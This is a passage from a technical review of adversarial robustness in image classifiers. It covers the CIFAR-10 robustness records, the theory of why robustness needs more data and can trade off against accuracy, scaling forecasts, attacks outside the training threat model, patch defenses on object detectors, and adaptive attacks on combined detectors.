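| 2020 | WideResNet-70-16 | Outside images | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 2021 | WideResNet-70-16 | Outside images | 92.23% | 66.56% |
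| 2023 | WideResNet-70-16 | 50 million synthetic | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| 2024 | WideResNet-94-16 | 300 million synthetic | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The best entry that used only CIFAR-10's own 50,000 training images reached 58.09%, so better training methods and larger networks account for about 14 points of the 30-point rise. The rest came with additional images and networks large enough to learn from them.

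The same architecture, WideResNet-70-16, reaches 57.14% with no added images, 65.87% with outside images and 70.69% with 50 million synthetic images. PreActResNet-18, a much smaller network, reaches 58.50% with 100 million synthetic images, slightly more than the larger network reaches with no added images.

*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) holds the record, which no newer entry had passed by April 2026. MeanSparse scores higher under AutoAttack but loses its lead under a tailored attack. Recent papers mostly try to improve smaller networks. *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (2025) reports 55.79% robust and 87.57% clean accuracy on a WideResNet-34-10, and *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) adds 4.99 points to a small ResNet-18.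 Both may be useful for networks of that size, but neither comes near the record.

Robust accuracy is lower on harder datasets. For ImageNet, Croce and colleagues list a best result of 59.68% robust accuracy and 78.62% clean accuracy at a budget of 4/255, half the budget used on CIFAR-10. For CIFAR-100 at 8/255, the best robust accuracy is 42.66%.

The record network mislabels 632 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images when they are unaltered, and 2,629 after an attack alters them in ways that people, in most cases, would barely notice. An attacker who can try four randomly chosen images has about a 70% chance that the network will mislabel at least one.

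### Robustness takes more data

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, noticed that an adversarially trained network classified nearly all of CIFAR-10's training images correctly under attack but only 47% of the test images, though it did well on unaltered test images. The network was evidently large enough to be robust on the images it had seen, but much of that robustness did not carry over to new ones.

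They studied the problem in a simple model with two classes, $y = +1$ and $y = -1$. A hidden pattern $\theta$ is the average image of the class $+1$, and $-\theta$ is the average image of the other. Every example is its class average plus random noise:

$$x = y\,\theta + \text{noise}$$

Suppose each image has 10,000 values, every entry of $\theta$ is either 1 or −1, and the noise has a standard deviation of 5. The noise is much larger than the signal in any single value, but one labeled example is still enough to build a good classifier. The learner multiplies the example by its label to get the weights $w$, then classifies a new image by the sign of the weighted sum $w^\top x$. For a new image of class $+1$, this sum averages 10,000 with a standard deviation of about 2,600, so the classifier is right more than 99.9% of the time.

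Because the score is a weighted sum, an attacker who can shift each value by up to 0.25 can lower the score by 0.25 times the sum of the weights' absolute values. The weights contain the noise of the single training example, so that sum is about 40,700, and the attack lowers the score by about 10,200. This brings the average score to just below zero, and the classifier does no better than chance.

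Averaging four examples instead of using one halves the noise in each weight. The attack can then remove only about 5,400, and the classifier is again right more than 99.9% of the time. The extra examples barely changed clean accuracy, which was already near 100%, but they reduced the noise that the attacker could exploit.

Schmidt and colleagues prove that the gap grows with the size of the image. If the noise grows with the fourth root of the number of values $d$, one example is still enough for 99% clean accuracy, but the number needed for robust accuracy grows in proportion to $\epsilon^2\sqrt{d}$. Their lower bound for any learning algorithm is below this number only by a constant and a factor of $\log d$, so a better algorithm would still need most of the extra examples.

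Photographs are far more complicated than the data in this model, and the theorem does not give the number of images CIFAR-10 would need. It is consistent with the leaderboard, where the large jumps came with new images, and it helps explain why those images needed no labels. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) show in *Robust Alignment* that, in the same model, a learner can close the gap with about $\sqrt{d}$ unlabeled examples, which it labels using an initial, non-robust classifier.

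Schmidt's group also explains why handwritten digits are an easier case. Mądry's digit network kept 89.3% accuracy under the strongest attack its designers tried, which could change each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. Most pixels in these images are almost black or white, so a network can learn to round each one to the nearer extreme, which erases any change smaller than about half the range. Adding such a rounding layer by hand greatly reduced the number of training images needed for robustness. Rounding doesn't work for photographs, because their pixels take every value in between.

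### Training for too long

A shortage of images also makes it harmful to train for too long. Ordinary networks can usually keep training after they fit every training image without doing much worse on new ones. But Rice, Wong and Kolter found in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (2020) that during adversarial training, the loss on attacked test images eventually starts to rise while the loss on attacked training images keeps falling. This is called robust overfitting.

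*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), a doctoral thesis, reports experiments in which robust test accuracy jumped when the learning rate (the size of the weight updates) first dropped, after 100 passes through the data. Accuracy then declined for the rest of the run.

The simplest remedy is to keep a copy of the network from before the decline. In one test with an ℓ2 budget of 128/255, this cut the error rate under attack from 31.1% to 28.4%. Rice and colleagues found that plain PGD training, stopped at the right moment, matched the best methods of 2020. Some of newer methods' apparent gains over Mądry's original result may therefore have come from stopping training at a better time.

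Stopping early prevents the decline but doesn't supply the missing images. The thesis proposes a training objective that also largely removes the decline, but its reported peak robust accuracy is no higher than that of ordinary PGD training.

### The conflict with clean accuracy

More data would not help if robustness and accuracy were in conflict. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) constructed a problem in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* where the two conflict no matter how many examples the learner has.

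Each input again has a label $y$ of $+1$ or $-1$. One feature, $x_1$, equals the label with probability $p = 0.95$. The input also has a large number $d$ of weak features, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean $\eta y$ and standard deviation 1. Because $\eta$ is small, each weak feature is mostly noise. But with 10,000 weak features and $\eta = 0.03$, their average has the same sign as the label about 99.9% of the time. To achieve high clean accuracy, a classifier should therefore rely on the weak features and mostly ignore $x_1$.

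An attacker who may change every feature by $2\eta$, here 0.06, can make the weak features of a $+1$ input look exactly like those of a $-1$ input. The same change is far too small to turn $x_1$ from 1 into −1.

An input whose first feature, $x_1$, indicates class $+1$ and whose weak features indicate class $-1$ could be either unaltered or attacked. About 5 of every 100 unaltered inputs of class $-1$ look like this, because $x_1$ is wrong 5% of the time. So do about 95 of every 100 attacked inputs of class $+1$, because the attacker has reversed every feature except $x_1$. The classifier can't distinguish the two groups. Predicting $+1$ gets the 95 attacked inputs right and the 5 unaltered ones wrong, and predicting $-1$ does the opposite.

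Each percentage point of clean error therefore buys at most 19 points of robust accuracy. In general, a classifier with clean error $\delta$ satisfies

$$\text{robust accuracy} \;\le\; \frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

A classifier with 1% clean error can have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 4% clean error can have at most 76%. A classifier that ignores the weak features and uses only $x_1$ has 5% clean error and 95% robust accuracy, the most the bound allows at that clean error.

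It is unclear how closely real photographs resemble this problem. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training could improve clean accuracy when training images were scarce, especially on digits, but lowered it on the full datasets. They leave open the possibility that some classifier is both accurate and robust on real images. On the leaderboard, clean and robust accuracy have mostly risen together since 2018, so at least some of the accuracy loss in early networks was avoidable.

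Defense papers seldom say how much accuracy an ordinary classifier would have had. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, calculated the difference for all 186 robust networks on four RobustBench lists. The last two columns give the average loss of clean accuracy in percentage points:

| Dataset and budget | Networks | Compared with a similar ordinary network | Compared with the best ordinary classifier |
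|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 7.6 | 12.0 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 3.5 | 7.7 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 17.5 | 29.5 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 8.5 | 17.9 |

The most robust networks do better than these averages. The top ten on CIFAR-10 have a mean clean accuracy of 93.65%, compared with 99.5% for the best ordinary classifier, so on average they misclassify roughly 13 times as many unaltered images.

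The comparison with similar networks is inexact. Bunzel could find the accuracy of the identical architecture for only about half of the networks and used a similar one for the others. The ordinary CIFAR-10 networks were probably trained on the standard training set alone, whereas the leading robust networks had millions of extra images. An ordinary network trained on the same images might well score higher, so robustness could reduce accuracy by more than the table shows.

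Some of the loss in clean accuracy may be avoidable. Wang and colleagues studied training images so close to a decision boundary that a tenth of the usual perturbation budget was enough to change their predicted class. Attacking these images less strongly during training improved the network's clean accuracy and hardly affected its robustness. They tested the resulting method on small and medium-sized networks, so it is not yet clear whether it would help a network like the record holder.

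### What more computing would buy

Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that the 10-step attack now used in most CIFAR-10 work makes each training step take about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one. Faster attacks are risky. In *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), 10-step training of a WideResNet-34 took 536 seconds and a one-step version took 98, but the one-step network ended up with no robustness. Large networks and hundreds of millions of training images multiply the computation further. The record network took more than $10^{21}$ arithmetic operations to train, even though CIFAR-10 contains only small images in ten classes.

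Bartoldson and colleagues wanted to know how much further this could go. They trained WideResNets with 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million synthetic images, and used image generators of different quality. They then fitted formulas for the loss under attack, one of which is

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training images. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow. $E$ is what remains when both are infinite. Better synthetic images lower $B$ and $E$.

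According to the formula, the previous record holder, with 267 million parameters, was too large for the number of images it had learned from. A network with 79 million parameters, trained on more images with the same total computation, reached 71.59%, compared with 70.69% for the older network. The team then used a larger computation budget to train the network that reached 73.71%.

The forecast is that matching human accuracy of about 90% would take roughly $10^{30}$ operations, even with unlimited synthetic images as good as real ones. That is about a billion times what the record network used, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the AI chips of the time. More computation beyond that would add little, because the predicted accuracy levels off near 90%.

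A projection across nine orders of magnitude deserves some suspicion. It also assumes one family of networks, one training recipe and one dataset, and a better recipe would follow a different curve. Bartoldson and colleagues call for more efficient algorithms and better architectures rather than simply more computing. Still, the estimate is good evidence that nobody will get from 74% to 90% by enlarging today's networks.

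### Some attacked images really do change

The predicted plateau might come from an error in the formula, or it might mean that some attacked images have no right answer. To find out, three members of the team and GPT-4 labeled the 2,629 attacked images that the record network had misclassified. The team members did about 25 points worse on these images than on the unaltered originals.

The team counted an image as valid if at least two of the four people gave the original label, or if one did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 of the 2,629 images were invalid. In about 39% of these, the attack had produced a recognizable picture of something else, and most of the people made the same mistake as the network. The rest no longer clearly showed anything.

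An attack with a budget of 8/255 can sometimes change what a person sees in an image, although that budget is supposed to be too small to do so. One likely reason is that the attacked network is itself robust. An ordinary network responds to faint patterns that people ignore, so an attacker can fool it without visibly changing the image. Tsipras and colleagues found that robust networks depend more on features that people also find meaningful. To fool such a network, the attacker has to change those features, and at 32 × 32 pixels a small change can be enough to make a blurry horse look like a different animal.

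Assuming people would correctly label every image that the network got right, their average accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%, close to the predicted plateau. This estimate is based on only three people, all of whom worked on the project. The attack was also designed to fool the network, not people, so 90.46% does not measure how well people would resist an attack aimed at them.

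Invalid images make the benchmark somewhat unfair to the best networks, but they account for only a little over a quarter of this network's errors. Excluding them raises its robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49% and people's estimated accuracy to 96.46%. The network still gets about 1,900 images wrong even though the right answer is visible.

### The case for the defense

Researchers who work on adversarial training can fairly object to calling this a failure. The record network keeps 73.71% accuracy under an attack that reduces an ordinary WideResNet to 0%. The protection is also easy to check, because anyone can download one of the more than 80 robust models in Croce and colleagues' open library and try to break it. The group publishes lower figures when somebody succeeds. The record network's figure has not dropped after two years on a public leaderboard. None of the thirteen defenses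 that Tramèr's group examined in 2020 held up nearly as well.

Adversarial training makes attacks fail much more often, and it helps even more against an attacker who has to prepare examples on a different network. But the protection applies to the kind of change used in training, and the gains have shrunk. The best entry's score rose by 22.5 points between 2018 and 2021, by about 7 between 2021 and 2024, and not at all from then until April 2026.

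### Robustness without adversarial training?

Training on attacked images now requires so much computation that a method that avoided it would be very valuable. Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (2026), in *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, report one with 86.81% clean accuracy and 76.63% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. That robust accuracy would beat the record by three points.

Their network consists of units that behave like coupled oscillators. Each unit is a rotating arrow, and over a few rounds neighboring arrows pull one another toward a common direction while the image pushes on them. A disturbance to a few units is meant to die out because their neighbors pull them back. The network first learns without labels, by predicting one altered view of an image from another, and then learns to classify in the usual way.

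RobustBench's rules exclude this version of the network because the arrows start in random directions. Habibi and colleagues used a variant of AutoAttack for randomized defenses, which averages gradients over 20 random starts. Several of their other checks gave the results expected for a network with usable gradients: more PGD steps lowered accuracy, and Square Attack did worse than the gradient-based attacks.

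Examples prepared on a separate ResNet-50 reduced accuracy to 70.59%, six points lower than the 76.63% measured under direct attack. The network's true robust accuracy must therefore be below 76.63%. Athalye's group listed this pattern, in which transferred examples do more damage than a direct attack, as one of the signs of gradient masking. By contrast, examples from an ordinary network barely affected Mądry's network. Habibi and colleagues report the discrepancy and say that stronger tailored attacks may lower the figure further.

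There are two other reasons for caution. Increasing the arrows from two dimensions to four raised clean accuracy to about 92% but left robust accuracy at 0.03%, and no theory predicts such an abrupt change. The comparison with earlier work makes the test look more reliable than it is. It lists the purifier DiffPure at 71.29% under the same protocol, more than 20 points above DiffPure's accuracy under Lee and Kim's 2023 attack. The protocol could easily overestimate the robustness of another randomized defense by as much.

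The paper appeared in September 2026, and no outside group seems to have published an attack on the method yet.

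## What happens when the attacker makes a change that training did not cover?

Adversarial training teaches a network to resist the kinds of changes used in training, which for most networks on the leaderboards are ℓ∞ changes of one fixed size. An attacker may instead change a few pixels a lot, tilt the picture, or stick a printed patch on an object. Against some of these changes, an adversarially trained network does little better than an ordinary one.

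### A cube, a sphere and a diamond

The changes within an ℓ∞ budget form a cube centered on the original image, and those within an ℓ2 budget form a sphere. The ℓ1 distance adds up the sizes of the changes, and the changes within an ℓ1 budget form a diamond with its corners on the axes. At each corner, the attacker uses the whole budget on a single pixel value.

*RAMP* (2024), which trains networks against all three, uses the standard CIFAR-10 budgets below. The last two columns are in steps of the 0–255 scale:

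| Budget | Largest change to one value | Change per value if spread evenly over all 3,072 |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞, 8/255 | 8 | 8 |
| ℓ2, 0.5 | 127.5 | 2.3 |
| ℓ1, 12 | 255 | 1.0 |

None of these shapes contains another. A corner of the cube, where every value has moved 8 steps, has an ℓ1 size of about 96, which is eight times the ℓ1 budget. The ℓ1 attacker, in turn, can change 12 values from fully dark to fully bright, which is far outside the cube. A network that resists every change in the cube has not been trained on changes like that.

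### Breaking the rule of a competition

Mądry's group invited others to attack its handwritten-digit network, with the rule that no pixel could change by more than 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. Sharma and Chen (2017), in *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-based Adversarial Examples*, dropped the rule. Their attack, EAD, adds an ℓ1 term to the Carlini and Wagner attack and minimizes

$$c \cdot f(x+\delta) + \beta\|\delta\|_1 + \|\delta\|_2^2$$

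A larger $\beta$ makes the attack favor a few large changes over many small ones. Sharma and Chen prepared the examples on three ordinary networks and transferred them to Mądry's network. One version of the attack fooled it on 99.6% of 1,000 digits with an average ℓ1 size of 58, equivalent to flipping 58 of the 784 pixels from black to white. PGD did about as well once they raised its limit to 0.8, but its changes had an average ℓ1 size of 271. The digits that Sharma and Chen displayed as barely distorted came from a version that made smaller changes and fooled the network 39.9% of the time.

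Training with a larger budget did not solve the problem. The network retrained with a budget of 0.4 got only 11.35% of unaltered digits right, about what a network scores by always giving the same answer.

Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, trace the weakness to the network's first layer. That layer learns thresholds near 0.3 and 0.7, so it mostly ignores changes of less than about 0.3 to a black or white pixel. An ℓ1 attacker can push a few pixels past the threshold, but a gradient attack has difficulty finding these changes because a unit below its threshold has a slope of zero.

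They also trained a digit network with ℓ∞ adversarial training and attacked it with an ℓ1 budget of 10. Their gradient attack left 66.9% accuracy, while an attack that uses only the network's labels left 15.0%. All the ℓ1 attacks together left 12.1%, compared with 12.4% for an ordinary network. ℓ∞ training had therefore produced no ℓ1 robustness, and the network had looked robust to the gradient attack because its gradients were masked.

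### Why resisting one change can cost resistance to another

Tramèr and Boneh also prove that a conflict exists in the simple problem that Tsipras and colleagues used to compare robustness with accuracy. Each input has one strong feature and, in the earlier example, 10,000 weak ones.

As before, an ℓ∞ attacker who moves every feature by 0.06 reverses all the weak ones and barely affects the strong one. An ℓ1 attacker with a total budget of 2 can reverse the strong feature, from 1 to −1. Reversing the weak features would take a total change of 600, so this attacker does not change them.

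Now suppose an input's strong feature indicates class $+1$ and its weak features indicate class $-1$. It may be a $+1$ input after the ℓ∞ attack or a $-1$ input after the ℓ1 attack, and the two look exactly alike. Any answer is right in one case and wrong in the other. Across all inputs, the classifier's accuracies under the two attacks therefore satisfy

$$\text{accuracy under } \ell_\infty + \text{accuracy under } \ell_1 \;\le\; 100\%$$

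A classifier that always answers $+1$ gets 50% on each, and no classifier has a better average.

Small rotations and shifts create a similar conflict because they can move the strong feature to a different position. A classifier that relies on that feature can then fail to detect it, while one that ignores it is vulnerable to ℓ∞ changes. The proof shows only that such a conflict is possible, and experiments are needed to measure how large it is on real images.

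### Training on several kinds of change

Tramèr and Boneh tested this on CIFAR-10 by generating two attacked versions of every training image, one for each norm. The network then learned either from both versions or only from the one with the higher loss. The ℓ∞ budget was 4/255, half the usual one, and the ℓ1 budget was about 7.8:

| Training attack | No attack | ℓ∞ | ℓ1 | Attacker picks either |
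|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ only | 92.0% | 71.0% | 16.4% | 16.4% |
| ℓ1 only | 90.8% | 53.4% | 66.2% | 53.1% |
| Both versions | 91.1% | 64.1% | 60.8% | 59.4% |
| Worse version | 91.2% | 65.7% | 62.5% | 61.1% |

Joint training is worthwhile if the attacker can choose between types of change. However, its accuracy is about five points lower against ℓ∞ changes and four points lower against ℓ1 changes than that of a network trained only for that attack. The jointly trained networks reached 100% accuracy on their training images, so the difficulty was in making robustness generalize to new images.

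The loss in accuracy was larger on handwritten digits, where the attacker could choose among all three norms. Separate networks reached 91.1% against ℓ∞, 78.5% against ℓ1 and 71.8% against ℓ2, but the best joint network reached only 52.4%. It had learned the same thresholds and masked its gradients against ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks.

An attacker can also combine two kinds of change, for example by using half the allowed rotation and half the allowed ℓ∞ budget. A CIFAR-10 network trained on both kinds kept 65.7% accuracy when the attacker had to choose one, and 56.0% when the attacker could combine them. So a network that resists each change separately may still fail when they are combined.

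### Rotation, fog and bent images

Accuracy is even lower against changes that training left out entirely. When the attacker could rotate an image by up to 30 degrees and shift it by up to 3 pixels, Tramèr and Boneh's ℓ∞-trained CIFAR-10 network kept about 9% accuracy, compared with 5.9% for an ordinary network.

Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, built attacks that imitate fog, snow and other visible disturbances. Their fog attack optimizes the settings of a program that normally draws random fog, so that the fog misleads the classifier. Random fog and snow had little effect on the classifiers, but optimized versions caused confident mistakes.

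They scored each network by its accuracy relative to the best network trained on the same attack, so 100 means equally good. The average below covers fog, snow, elastic distortion (a smooth bending of the image), JPEG-style changes, a striped noise called Gabor noise, and ℓ1 changes. The networks learned from 100 ImageNet classes, and the ℓ∞ budgets are on the 0–255 scale:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Score against ℓ∞ | Average score, six unforeseen attacks |
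|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| ℓ∞, budget 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| ℓ∞, budget 16 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| ℓ∞, budget 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |

Some robustness carries over, since every hardened network scores higher than the ordinary one on unforeseen attacks. But raising the training budget from 4 to 16 improved the ℓ∞ score by 17 points and lowered the average score on unforeseen attacks by almost five. Robustness from ℓ2 training carried over better, with a best average of 50.7.

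Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, give plain accuracies for CIFAR-10 networks trained on a single kind of change:

| Attack | ℓ∞-trained | ℓ2-trained |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.5% | 91.1% |
| ℓ∞, 8/255 | 51.0% | 29.4% |
| ℓ2, 0.5 | 59.4% | 70.0% |
| Elastic distortion | 51.0% | 45.1% |
| Snow | 36.8% | 24.6% |
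| Small shifts of individual pixels | 6.3% | 0.8% |
| Worst of 12 attacks for each image | 1.3% | 0.1% |

The ℓ∞-trained network's accuracy averages 48.7% over the 12 attacks but falls to 1.3% when the attacker can choose among them. Talluri describes the same pattern in MultiRobustBench, a 2023 comparison of 16 networks under nine attacks at 20 strengths, where worst-case accuracy was below random guessing.

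Blur is a different sort of test because researchers usually apply it at random instead of optimizing it to fool the network. Tramèr and Boneh cite two studies in which no single classifier did best on all the random corruptions tested.

### Learning new attacks one after another

A defender who learns of a new attack could train the network further on that attack alone. Dai and colleagues tried this with a CIFAR-10 network trained against ℓ2 attacks. Ten passes through the data with pixel-shifting attacks raised its accuracy against them from 2.1% to 54.5%, but lowered its accuracy against ℓ2 attacks from 69.7% to 45.5%.

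Their remedy adds a penalty to the training loss, which becomes

$$L + \lambda \max_{x'} \|h(x') - h(x)\|_2$$

where $h(x)$ is the list of logits for the original image, $x'$ is any version the attack allows, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. They prove that the difference in a network's loss under two attacks is limited by how far each attack moves the logits, apart from a sampling error. Keeping the logits steady under one attack should therefore help against the other. With the penalty, the same sequence lowered ℓ2 accuracy only from 69.8% to 62.2%.

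They then added ℓ∞ changes and color shifts, for four attacks in all. When the attacker could pick the worst of the four for each image, the network trained only on the newest attack at each stage kept 2.5% accuracy. Mixing old attacks into each stage raised this to 29.4%, and adding the penalty raised it to 34.9%. Training from scratch on the worst of the four attacks reached a slightly higher 37.4%, but took 61 hours instead of 27. The penalty helped less against attacks outside the sequence, raising the ℓ∞-trained network's accuracy against the 12 attacks from 1.3% to only 5.5%.

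In *Robust CurveMoE*, Zhang and Wang (2026) use different weights in some layers for different inputs. They train one network against ℓ1 changes and another against ℓ∞ changes, then find a curve of intermediate weights that joins them. They take specialized versions of a few layers from points along the curve, and a small router chooses a version for each input. An attacker could trick the router into choosing badly, so they exclude versions that are very weak against any of the three norms.

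In August 2026 they reported 18.23% accuracy on CIFAR-100 and 39.65% on a 100-class subset of ImageNet when the attacker may choose among ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞. These are the best recent joint figures on those datasets, but the comparison includes only two earlier methods, and the new method beats them by a little over two points. *S2O* (Jin, Yi and colleagues, 2026) adds a penalty on correlated weights to RAMP and reports the best accuracy across the three norms on CIFAR-10. No single result is the best overall, because the datasets, budgets and lists of attacks differ.

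On CIFAR-100, the network misclassifies more than four in five images under attack, and it gets only 58.34% right with no attack. The measured accuracy under attack may also be too high. Zhang and Wang measured it with AutoAttack, and a router that switches abruptly between versions could make gradient attacks miss changes that cause errors.

### Patches on object detectors

In a patch attack, the attacker changes only one region of the image but can change it in any way. A common example is a printed square that prevents a model from detecting the person carrying it. Defenses usually try to find the patch and erase it before the detection model runs.

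Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, re-tested 11 defenses on 11 detectors with 94 types of patches. They measured average precision, which rewards a detector for finding people and penalizes false alarms. Patches left undefended detectors with an average of 30.7 out of 100. The table covers the nine defenses without a mathematical proof, first against patches made without regard to the defense and then against patches tailored to it:

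| Defense | What it looks for | Precision, ordinary patches | Tailored patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| NutNet | Areas unlike normal images | 76.5 | Weaker than DIFFender |
| PAD | Areas that do not belong in the scene | 76.1 | Largely held |
| NAPGuard | Known kinds of patch | 75.9 | Weakened |
| LGS | Sharp changes in texture | 71.6 | Bypassed by smoother patches |
| Adyolo | Known kinds of patch | 63.1 | Weakened |
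| SAC | Patch-shaped regions | 60.9 | Easily bypassed |
| Jedi | Areas with unusually dense detail | 58.9 | Largely held |
| Zmask | Unusually strong internal signals | 56.7 | Largely held |
| DIFFender | Areas a diffusion model finds unlikely | 56.2 | Relatively resistant |

PAD and DIFFender may simply be hard to attack with the methods used so far. Zheng and colleagues attribute PAD's resistance to a large, complex segmentation model that makes gradients difficult to optimize, and DIFFender's to randomness. Attacks on earlier defenses overcame these obstacles by using BPDA and averaging over random draws. PAD also takes about 30 seconds per image and sometimes mistakes people for patches.

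Jedi and Zmask come closer to real robustness because they look for properties that seem to make a patch effective. An attacker who suppresses those properties to avoid detection therefore also weakens the patch. Unfortunately, both were among the weaker defenses to begin with.

The performance of several of these defenses also depends on the patches used in training. Against one type of patch, a detector defended by SAC had a precision of 4.2. Retraining SAC on a more varied collection that did not include this type raised the precision to 71.3. The same retraining raised Adyolo's precision only from 18.3 to 22.4. More varied training can help against unfamiliar patches, but this test did not include patches tailored to the retrained defenses.

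### When is it fair to go outside the threat model?

Defenders can reply that a test should stay within the limits they stated. Tramèr and Boneh call it somewhat unfair to accuse Mądry's digit network of overfitting to ℓ∞ attacks, since it does exactly what it was trained to do. Sharma and Chen changed pixels by far more than 0.3, so their attack does not disprove the original claim.

The reply is fair when the question is whether a published figure is correct, or which of two training methods works better under the same conditions. Without a fixed limit, a critic could dismiss any defense by inventing a larger change.

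If a defender uses a robustness figure to argue that a system is safe to deploy, it is not fair to dismiss an attack for going beyond the limits used in training. Kang and colleagues point to advertisers who keep altering their ads to get past ad blockers. The defender has to show that the limits match what attackers can do, or test a wider range of changes and report the worst result for each image.

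## Do several weak defenses combined make a strong one?

A detector that misses 20% of adversarial examples is not much use on its own, but three used together might be. If their errors were independent, all three would miss the same example only 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 of the time, or 0.8%. A system that rejects an image if any of the three flags it would catch 99.2% of attacks. Even in this ideal case, the system would reject more ordinary images than a single detector would, since three detectors that each wrongly reject 5% would together reject about 14%.

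The 20% is a share of some fixed collection of adversarial examples, usually ones made without regard to the detector. An adaptive attacker instead searches for an image that gets past all three detectors at once. Suppose each detector accepted only one altered image in a thousand, independently of the others. Together they would accept one in a billion. The usual perturbation budget allows roughly 10^3,780 versions of a CIFAR-10 image, so about 10^3,771 would still get through, and the attacker needs only one that the classifier also mislabels. The defender's safety depends on how hard that image is to find, which can't be calculated by multiplying miss rates.

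### Turning a detector into an extra class

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) attacked ten detectors from seven papers, one at a time. Even against a static attack, six of the ten did much worse than their designers had reported, because the original tests had used weak attacks. A detector from Metzen's group, which takes its input from the classifier's inner layers, caught 99% of adversarial examples from simple attacks. Against the stronger Carlini and Wagner attack, it caught 81% and wrongly rejected 28% of ordinary images.

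For an attacker who knows the detector, they merged the two networks into a single classifier with one extra class, "adversarial":

$$G_{N+1}(x) = \big(1 + D(x)\big)\,\max_{j \le N} Z_j(x), \qquad G_k(x) = Z_k(x) \;\text{ for } k = 1, \dots, N$$

Here $Z_1$ to $Z_N$ are the classifier's logits for the $N$ real classes, and $D(x)$ is the detector's output, which is positive for images it flags. Suppose the highest logit is 8, for "dog". If the detector's output is 0.5, the extra class gets 1.5 × 8 = 12, which is now the highest. If the output is −0.5, the extra class gets 4 and "dog" remains the highest. This assumes that the highest logit is positive. An ordinary targeted attack that makes $G$ label a picture of a cat "dog" has therefore produced an image that the classifier mislabels and the detector accepts.

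The form of $G$ matters because no value of the constant $c$ in the Carlini and Wagner attack works well if the loss varies by several orders of magnitude. $G$ avoids this problem by staying close to linear. The same construction failed against a detector from Feinman's group, which switches off random units in the network and flags an image if the predictions vary too much. This detector measures variation in probabilities rather than logits, so the scale of the loss varied too widely. The detector still caught 60% of the examples, and on that result alone would have looked fairly robust. Carlini and Wagner then dropped $G$ and attacked many fixed random versions of the network at once, which succeeded 98% of the time.

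Five of the ten detectors gave no protection at all. One of these relied on a quirk of the MNIST digits, whose border pixels are almost always black until an attack changes them. For the other five, the table gives the average ℓ2 distortion of a successful targeted attack:

| Detector | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.05 | 0.169 |
| Grosse (classifier retrained with an "adversarial" class) | 2.26 | Less than 5% higher |
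| Gong (separate network that reads the image) | 2.31 | Less than 5% higher |
| Metzen (network that reads inner layers) | Not designed for MNIST | 0.227 |
| Feinman, density (similarity to training images in the last hidden layer) | 3.81 | Fails against static attacks |
| Feinman, random units off | 3.68 | 1.1 |

On digits, people begin to notice the changes at a distortion of about 3.8. On CIFAR-10, the changes stayed imperceptible even at 1.1. Keeping the detector's weights secret did not help much either. An attacker who trained a copy of Grosse's defense on separate data fooled the original 98% of the time, with 4% more distortion than the same attack needed without a defense.

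### Feature squeezing

Later that year, Warren He and colleagues tested whether such components work better together. They tried two combinations whose parts were meant to complement each other and a third made of unrelated detectors. For each dataset, they drew 100 random test images, dropped any the classifier already got wrong, and ran adapted versions of the Carlini and Wagner attack with full knowledge of the defense.

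Feature squeezing detects adversarial examples by comparing a classifier's output on an image with its output on cruder copies. Reducing the number of color levels erases small changes to many pixels, and a median filter removes large changes to a few, so each should catch attacks that evade the other. Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*, reported that the method caught 98% of adversarial examples on MNIST and 85% on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, while rejecting about 5% of ordinary images. Those examples came from eleven static attacks, and they said they could not guarantee the defense against an adaptive one.

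Color reduction rounds the pixel values, so it has no useful gradient. He and colleagues ran the attack on the network without the rounding and checked after every step whether the rounded image was also misclassified. They repeated this from several random starting points and kept the successful image with the smallest change. To attack the complete detector, they used the gradients for the original and the filtered copy together. They again left out the rounding, but kept only images for which the network's probabilities for the original, filtered and rounded versions agreed closely enough to avoid an alarm.

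The attacks on these settings succeeded on every image. The average distortions were:

| What the attack had to defeat | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 1.38 | 0.214 |
| Median filter | 1.57 | 0.205 |
| Fewer color levels | 3.86 | 0.945 |
| Complete detector | 4.76 | 0.601 |

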